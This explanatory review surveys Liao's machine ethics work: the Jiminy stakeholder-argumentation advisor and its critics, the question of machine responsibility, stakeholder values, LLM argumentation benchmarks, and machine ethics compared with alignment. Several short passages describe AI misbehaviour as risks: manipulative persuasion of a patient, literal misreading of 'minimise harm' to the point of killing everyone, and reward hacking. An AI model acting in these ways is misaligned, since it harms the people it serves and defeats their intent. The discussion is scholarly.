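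Liao, Pardo and colleagues explain in a short summary of their work, also called *The Jiminy Advisor*, why the advisor is useful even if people have to foresee the situations and could settle the dilemmas before the machine goes on sale. Stakeholders can change during a machine's lifetime, and Jiminy lets its operators add or remove them while keeping a record of who supported which decision.

All stakeholders also have to use the same formal language and accept the same basic facts. The paper partly addresses this restriction by letting them disagree about what those facts count as. A remark may count as blasphemy under one stakeholder's constitutive norms but not under another's. Likewise, the paper treats the threat in the speaker example as a plain fact only for brevity, and notes that the stakeholders could argue about whether it is one.

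Computing time is another difficulty. Each level adds arguments or attacks, and the number of candidate extensions can grow exponentially. For urgent decisions, such as those of a self-driving car, Liao and colleagues suggest that Jiminy start at level 1 and move up through the levels until time runs out. They expect higher levels to generally give better recommendations, but in the speaker example, a device that ran out of time at level 3 would face more conflicts than one that stopped at level 2. Another option is the grounded extension, which contains only what follows without choosing a side in any unresolved conflict. It is quick to compute but often gives no recommendation. At level 3 of the speaker example, it contains no obligations.

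Someone also has to write the ranking rules. The paper takes them as given and says that their source depends on the field of use. It compares them to the rules of private international law, which decide which country's law applies to a cross-border dispute. As a safeguard, a stakeholder can't use its own contested view of the facts to trigger a ranking in its favour. Even so, the 2019 problem of who ranks the values remains in a new form, since someone must now rank the stakeholders. The paper calls ranking them a last resort but relies on it to settle its main example.

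The ranking rules may still not produce a single answer. Jiminy can then let the machine choose freely, or pass on the obligations from a largest possible group of non-conflicting extensions. The short summary adds that designers can specify defaults for such cases.

### Later work

The 2023 paper reports no implementation or trial. Its plans for future work are theoretical, such as finding the conditions under which each level resolves every dilemma. In the summary, Liao and his co-authors acknowledge that, apart from the obvious engineering problems, the shortcomings of any method for resolving moral conflicts are still hard to evaluate.

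The most detailed criticism comes from the doctoral thesis of Alcaraz, whose committee included Slavkovik. Alcaraz praises Jiminy for its transparency and for not requiring the stakeholders to share one ethical theory, but also finds that it needs a lot of hand-written knowledge and computation and can't handle uncertainty about an action's consequences. Transparency may also lead stakeholders to tell their avatars very little. A manufacturer may not want to reveal how its product works or what it has agreed with other companies, and anything it does reveal can be used against it in the argument.

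Alcaraz built and tested an adapted version, in which avatars judge a learning program's actions after the fact and the program learns to avoid violations. The test used a simulated taxi on a ten-by-ten grid, with a taxi company and law enforcement as stakeholders. Three norms forbade driving on the pavement, speeding, and stopping on the road. For example, the company's avatar argues that taxis may stop on the road to pick up passengers, and the law's avatar replies that this exception doesn't apply if there is parking nearby. The program quickly learned to avoid violations and still did its job almost as well as possible. Designers can also remove the avatars after training, which keeps the stakeholders' information private.

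This shows that avatars arguing about exceptions can guide a learning machine in a very simple world. It doesn't test the four levels, because the adapted version leaves conflicts between norms to the learning program. The adapted version also uses a fixed ranking of stakeholders to break deadlocks between two stakeholders' arguments, which the original design was meant to avoid.

Dennis and Fisher (2024) make a more general criticism in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*. They argue that collecting values from stakeholders isn't enough to guarantee that a machine's ethical reasoning is correct, and they want researchers to define general properties that such systems can be checked against. The calculations above support this concern, since checking that "comply with the law" survives whenever there is no danger would have exposed the problem with the speaker's list of contraries.

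Some of Jiminy's developers are now working on a dialogue-based version. In *Advanced Intelligent Systems and Reasoning*, Pardo, van der Torre and Yu restate the speaker example, suggest moral discussion through realistic dialogue, and discuss a platform for user studies at ZLAIRE. The University of Luxembourg's *A DJ for Machine Ethics* describes the resulting project, "Dialogue Jiminy", which runs from 2025 to 2028. Avatars will try to persuade one another and will control how they use their stakeholders' norms, which may ease Alcaraz's worry about forced disclosure. Plans also include an interface in ordinary language and case studies as a proof of concept.

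The speaker's dilemma remains open even for those who posed it. In *Whistleblowing and the machine*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), including van der Torre, return to both the speaker and the smart home. They say it is unclear whether such devices have a duty to alert the authorities about what happens in a private home. They personally favour a very high degree of privacy there, and they call on government regulators to take a position.

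## What does Liao think machines can and should do in ethics?

Liao thinks machines should make ethical decisions but can't be responsible for them. His fullest account is an essay on the philosophical foundations of machine ethics, first published in the Chinese edition of *Social Sciences in China* in 2024. In it, he argues that people will hand over more and more decisions to machines in any case. For example, clinics around the world are short of nursing staff, so people will use care robots at home, where a patient's privacy can conflict with the patient's safety. Designers can't list every such situation in advance, so the robots need some way to weigh duties themselves.

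Liao starts from four ways in which machine ethics differs from human ethics: machines are weak agents, their decisions have to balance the values of many stakeholders, they have to reflect cultural differences, and they have to explain themselves to people. He doesn't want to build machine ethics on a single moral theory. Theories of duty have trouble with conflicting rules and exceptions, theories that judge actions by their consequences have trouble measuring and adding up people's welfare, and virtue ethics has to say which virtues count and what to do when they conflict.

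### Machines as weak agents

An agent acts intentionally if its beliefs and desires determine what it does, but philosophers disagree about what it takes to have them. Realists require understanding and consciousness. Instrumentalists require only that it be useful to describe a system in these terms, as when a chess player says that the computer "wants" to trade queens. Liao accepts that machines have intentions only in the instrumentalist sense. They also feel no pain or fear, and they calculate their choices instead of reflecting on them freely. He concludes that they can't bear responsibility, and that their decisions express the moral aims of people.

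Li Jianhua, a philosopher at Wuhan University, also argues in *Ethical Reflection on Human-Machine Relationship in the Age of Intelligence* (2024) that humans bear full responsibility for AI rather than sharing it with machines. Li concludes from this that the ethics of robots can only mean the ethics of the people who design and use them, while Liao still wants the machine itself to reason about right and wrong.

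He doesn't think generative AI changes this, even though it can produce things that nobody could fully predict. In his view, a trained model is a complicated function, static and cut off from the real world, so it isn't directed at objects the way human minds are.

This is a poor description of the AI agents of 2026, which search the web, run programs and use the results to choose their next step. The model's parameters usually stay fixed while it works, so "static" still describes them. But the whole system can keep notes, react to events and change things outside itself, so it is no longer cut off from the world.

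Liao's conclusion about responsibility doesn't depend on this premise. A thermostat also reacts to the world, and nobody holds it responsible. He argues that machines can't be responsible because they lack consciousness, feeling and free choice, and tool use alone provides none of these. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that machines lack them, and Liao treats artificial consciousness as an open question.

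Liao writes that a machine would be responsible for harm if it understood its duties in the realist sense or could foresee the harm. He adds that these conditions assume the strong sense of agency, so "foresee" must mean more than predicting correctly, and the argument again depends on consciousness. An agent that lists the likely damage before it deletes a database foresees harm in the everyday sense, but that would not meet Liao's condition on its own.

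Tool-using agents are harder to reconcile with Liao's other conclusion, that a machine's decisions reflect the ethical views of the people involved. The longer an agent works alone, the more choices it makes that no stakeholder had considered. Liao notes that a group is often clearly responsible for a machine's action, but it is much less clear which members are, and he calls for better ways to assign responsibility. The need becomes more urgent as agents do more on their own, since in his view the machine can't take any of the blame.

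### Whose values?

If a machine's decisions should express people's moral aims, designers have to decide whose aims to include. For a driverless car, Liao lists regulators who care about legality, manufacturers who care about liability and their image, and passengers and pedestrians who care about their own safety. He sets three requirements for combining such views. People must be able to see which considerations shaped the result, the method must handle the logical links between norms (as when one stakeholder's norm triggers another's in the smart speaker example), and the result must be fair.

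Liao thinks a fair decision should reflect how strongly the machine affects each stakeholder and treat all stakeholders' opinions fairly. These requirements can conflict. A pedestrian may have far more at stake than a manufacturer, which is a reason to give the pedestrian's view more weight, but the manufacturer could object that this isn't equal treatment. Liao doesn't say how to balance the two requirements.

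He discusses culture using international surveys about driverless cars and similar dilemmas. People in most countries agree on saving humans, saving more lives and saving the young, but the weight they give to sex or social status varies by country. People are less willing to sacrifice one person for many in societies where they are more cautious about leaving existing relationships.

Liao suggests that when a care robot's patient refuses medicine, people in the West may tend to respect the patient's autonomy, while people in the East may stress the guardian's duty to know about the refusal. This contrast is too coarse to program into a robot, because many patients in either region would disagree with the view attributed to their culture. Programming it in would also conflict with his requirement of fairness, since a machine that follows the local majority can be unfair to dissenters. It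 would be better to follow his own emphasis on stakeholders and find out what this patient and this family think.

### Explanations that people can use

Liao expects people to be reluctant to let machines replace human decisions, even if the machines' choices meet human ethical standards, unless the machines can explain and defend those choices. A good explanation is true to the machine's reasoning and no longer than the listener needs. To give one, the machine needs a model of what the listener already believes. Liao also wants machines to recognise users' emotions and take them into account.

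Liao doesn't trust language models to explain themselves. When a chatbot gives a reason for its answer, the reason is another output of the same kind, and no higher-level mechanism checks it. But he thinks language models can translate the steps of a separate reasoning program into ordinary language.

Modeling the user's beliefs and feelings also creates a risk that Liao doesn't discuss. He includes persuasion among the aims of such dialogues, and a robot that can predict which reasons will persuade an anxious patient could use them to talk the patient out of a justified refusal. An explanation can describe the robot's reasoning accurately and still leave out points that would strengthen the patient's case.

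### Explicit rules or human judgements

Liao compares two ways of giving machines ethics, and then combines them. Knowledge-based methods start from explicit norms and values. Liao illustrates them with Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper, which he had used in a 2019 essay, *Practical Reasoning About Norms, Values and Preferences*:

- For happiness, don't work in summer.
- For survival, work in summer.
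- For justice, don't give food to those who don't work.
- Out of compassion, give food to those who don't work.

The ant ranks survival above happiness and works, while the grasshopper ranks happiness above survival and doesn't work. Whether the ant should later feed the grasshopper depends on how the ant ranks justice and compassion. The reasoning is easy to follow, but someone has to supply the norms, and that is difficult to do across many cultures.

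Someone also has to supply the ranking, and Liao acknowledges that this is often hard because so much depends on context. Some dilemmas remain even with a ranking. The alternative is to aggregate the stakeholders' views into a collective one, but he says the principles behind aggregation need further study. He also leaves open how to deal with unfairness in a procedure with several levels, such as the Jiminy advisor's. This gap is significant because fairness is one of his own three requirements, and neither ranking nor aggregation guarantees it.

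Data-based methods start from people's judgements about particular cases, so nobody has to choose a moral theory in advance. These judgements can reflect details that a rule would miss. Language models can also learn the moral norms of different cultures from text. Liao wants people to use this ability only to describe what a culture believes, not to prescribe what is right.

The drawback is that the reasons behind the judgements remain hidden. Liao also warns that methods that follow the statistics can lead to a tyranny of the majority. Explicit systems can have this problem too, but they at least show which norm defeated the minority's, whereas a trained model may contain no visible trace of the minority's view.

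Liao therefore favours combining the two. In one version, a language model translates what stakeholders say into formal norms, and a separate program draws the conclusions. In another, people build a tree of arguments, and a learning program adjusts the arguments' weights to fit the data. Liao and his colleagues used the second approach to detect fraud in online sales, with a tree based on legal norms about fraud.

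He suggests transferring it to ethics, but the data there usually consist of people's opinions, whereas investigators can often establish whether a sale was fraudulent and so test the weights against the truth. In ethics, the weights could therefore still favor the majority's views, even if every stakeholder's arguments are in the tree.

### Learning principles from the public

Liao had already worked on a data-based method with the two Andersons and Edmond Awad, who had led a large international survey on driverless cars. *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* (2020) proposes this method in three steps. Researchers write vignettes, short stories that force a choice between values. Members of the public then say what they would choose, and a learning program extracts principles from their answers. Policymakers can read these principles as short policy statements,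 and machines can follow them as rules.

In this kind of learning, as Liao's essay describes it, each case has two possible actions with scores for their ethical consequences, and a person marks the better one. The program looks for a principle that covers all the preferred choices and none of the rejected ones. The care robot's ten-clause principle came from a similar process.

Take an invented example in which a robot can alert a carer or leave the patient alone. In one vignette, alerting the carer is 2 points better at preventing harm and 1 point worse at respecting autonomy, and people prefer it. In another, it is only 1 point better at preventing harm and 2 points worse at respecting autonomy, and people prefer to leave the patient alone. One principle that fits both answers has two clauses:

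- Prefer an action that is at least 2 points better at preventing harm and at most 1 point worse at respecting autonomy.
- Prefer an action that is at least 2 points better at respecting autonomy and at most 1 point worse at preventing harm.

The principle also covers some new cases. If alerting the carer is 2 points better at preventing harm and equal on autonomy, the first clause supports it. But if it is 1 point better at preventing harm and 1 point worse on autonomy, neither clause favours either action, and the public would have to judge another vignette.

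Awad and colleagues strongly recommend involving ethicists, lawyers and other experts, and suggest that policymakers could use citizens' preferences to break a tie when the experts can't agree. This limits the power of the majority, but the public may well be divided on the same questions. If the program learns only which answer the majority chose for each vignette, a majority of 51% produces the same principle as a majority of 99%.

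### Can language models do the reasoning?

Liao's combined method uses a separate program for the reasoning, which would be unnecessary if language models could reliably work out which arguments to accept. He and four Zhejiang colleagues investigated that possibility in *Argumentation Computation with Large Language Models* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024).

Li and colleagues built a benchmark of varied argument graphs, with detailed explanations of the algorithms for computing their extensions. To compute the grounded extension, which includes neither side of an unresolved conflict, the algorithm accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and repeats these steps until nothing changes.

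Three of the same researchers joined Liao for *Exploring formal defeasible reasoning of large language models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Defeasible reasoning uses rules that allow exceptions, such as "birds usually fly", so the models have to work out the arguments as well as the conflicts between them. The study uses chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its intermediate steps. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark from Ankara, reports that the study tests models on artificial rule sets that require reasoning chains of different lengths.

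Deveci and colleagues tested 18 models on 1,440 problems across twelve kinds of task, most of which involve building arguments from rules as well as evaluating them. The best, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, completely solved 82.4% of the problems. They didn't test Claude or OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, so the best model available in 2026 may do better.

The remaining errors matter for ethics because a single wrong attack can reverse the advice, as in the smart speaker example. When asked to find where the support for a rejected claim fails and which arguments defeat it, Gemini 3.8 Flash earned 93.6% of the partial credit but got only 57.5% of the answers completely right. It solved 92.9% of the problems that used the "last link" principle from the corporal's puzzle but only 71.8% of those that used "weakest link", although the two sets contained different problems.

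Deveci and colleagues trained a small Qwen model, which raised its overall success on new problems from 20.4% to 53.3%. Success rose from 24.4% to 80% on tasks that required changing a dispute to reach a given result, but only from 16.4% to 26.6% on tasks that required analysing a dispute.

Conventional programs are much more dependable at this. Deveci and colleagues compared two separately written programs on 11,400 sets of rules, and they always agreed on which claims to accept. This supports Liao's proposal to let a language model translate and a separate program reason. The main risk is then mistranslation, since a program that reasons perfectly from a mistranslated norm still gives bad advice. Almost all the ArgGYM tasks use symbols instead of ordinary language, so they provide little evidence about how well models would translate what a patient or a manufacturer says.

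### What could go wrong

Liao warns that a machine without common sense could misinterpret an instruction to minimise harm. It might kill everyone to minimise harm in the long run, because nobody would then be left to suffer. To follow the instruction as people intend it, the machine would need to understand what harm is in the real world.

Liao also warns that the ability to reason about ethics doesn't guarantee alignment with human values. A machine can reach a wrong conclusion, and its ethical reasoning can easily be manipulated. One person's mistake may remain an exception, but a widely used machine can repeat the same mistake everywhere. People also judge machines more harshly than humans. They demand that driverless cars be much safer than today's cars, while overestimating how safe their own driving is. They also prefer that humans make life-and-death decisions.

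Liao proposes testing machines on typical cases from each field whose answers experts accept. This could catch systematic errors in ordinary situations, but it is unlikely to catch a machine that misunderstands harm in some extreme way, because it might still answer all the typical cases correctly.

Liao gives these warnings in a list of open problems at the end of the essay and doesn't develop them into a wider argument about the dangers of advanced AI. No title in dblp's list of his publications up to May 2025 is about superintelligence or catastrophic risk, though the list leaves out his Chinese essays.

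### Machine ethics or AI alignment?

Liao says the main method of machine ethics is "ethical alignment", which means making machines' behaviour match the ethical values of human society. He derives this from his first claim. Because machines are weak agents without moral aims of their own, they have to take those aims from people.

Liao's Jiminy coauthor Slavkovik distinguishes machine ethics from AI alignment. In *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (2025), Vishwanath and Slavkovik write that machine ethics researchers try to build ethical theories into machines, while alignment researchers try to make AI behave as humans intend. Machine ethics draws mostly on moral philosophy, and alignment borrows more from political philosophy, including ideas about how people who disagree can reach a consensus. The two fields overlap where alignment researchers want AI to respect human norms and values.

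By these definitions, much of Liao's work is closer to alignment than its name suggests, although his tools, explicit norms and logic, are more typical of machine ethics. He looks for ways to combine stakeholders' values without requiring a shared moral theory. He therefore faces the problems that Vishwanath and Slavkovik see in relying on consensus, such as deciding which groups to include and keeping up as their values change. If all the stakeholders accept a cruel practice, balancing their views gives no reason to reject it. Vishwanath and Slavkovik suggest that moral theories could help here.

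Liao's approach also leaves out much of what alignment researchers work on. Vishwanath and Slavkovik give the example of reward hacking, in which a learning program scores well on its assigned measure without doing what people wanted. Liao's methods mostly address what a machine ought to do, and working that out doesn't ensure that a trained agent will do it unless something like Jiminy's governor can block its other actions.

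Xia (2025), a philosopher at Beijing Normal University's Zhuhai campus, doubts that alignment can work as the main approach. Xia argues in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that machines without common sense can't accurately capture complex human values. Machines that learn through a body in the world might do better by developing their own values, but values hostile to humans could threaten human survival. Xia therefore proposes "value symbiosis" between humans and machines in place of alignment. Liao shares the worry about common sense, but in his approach people still have to supply the values.
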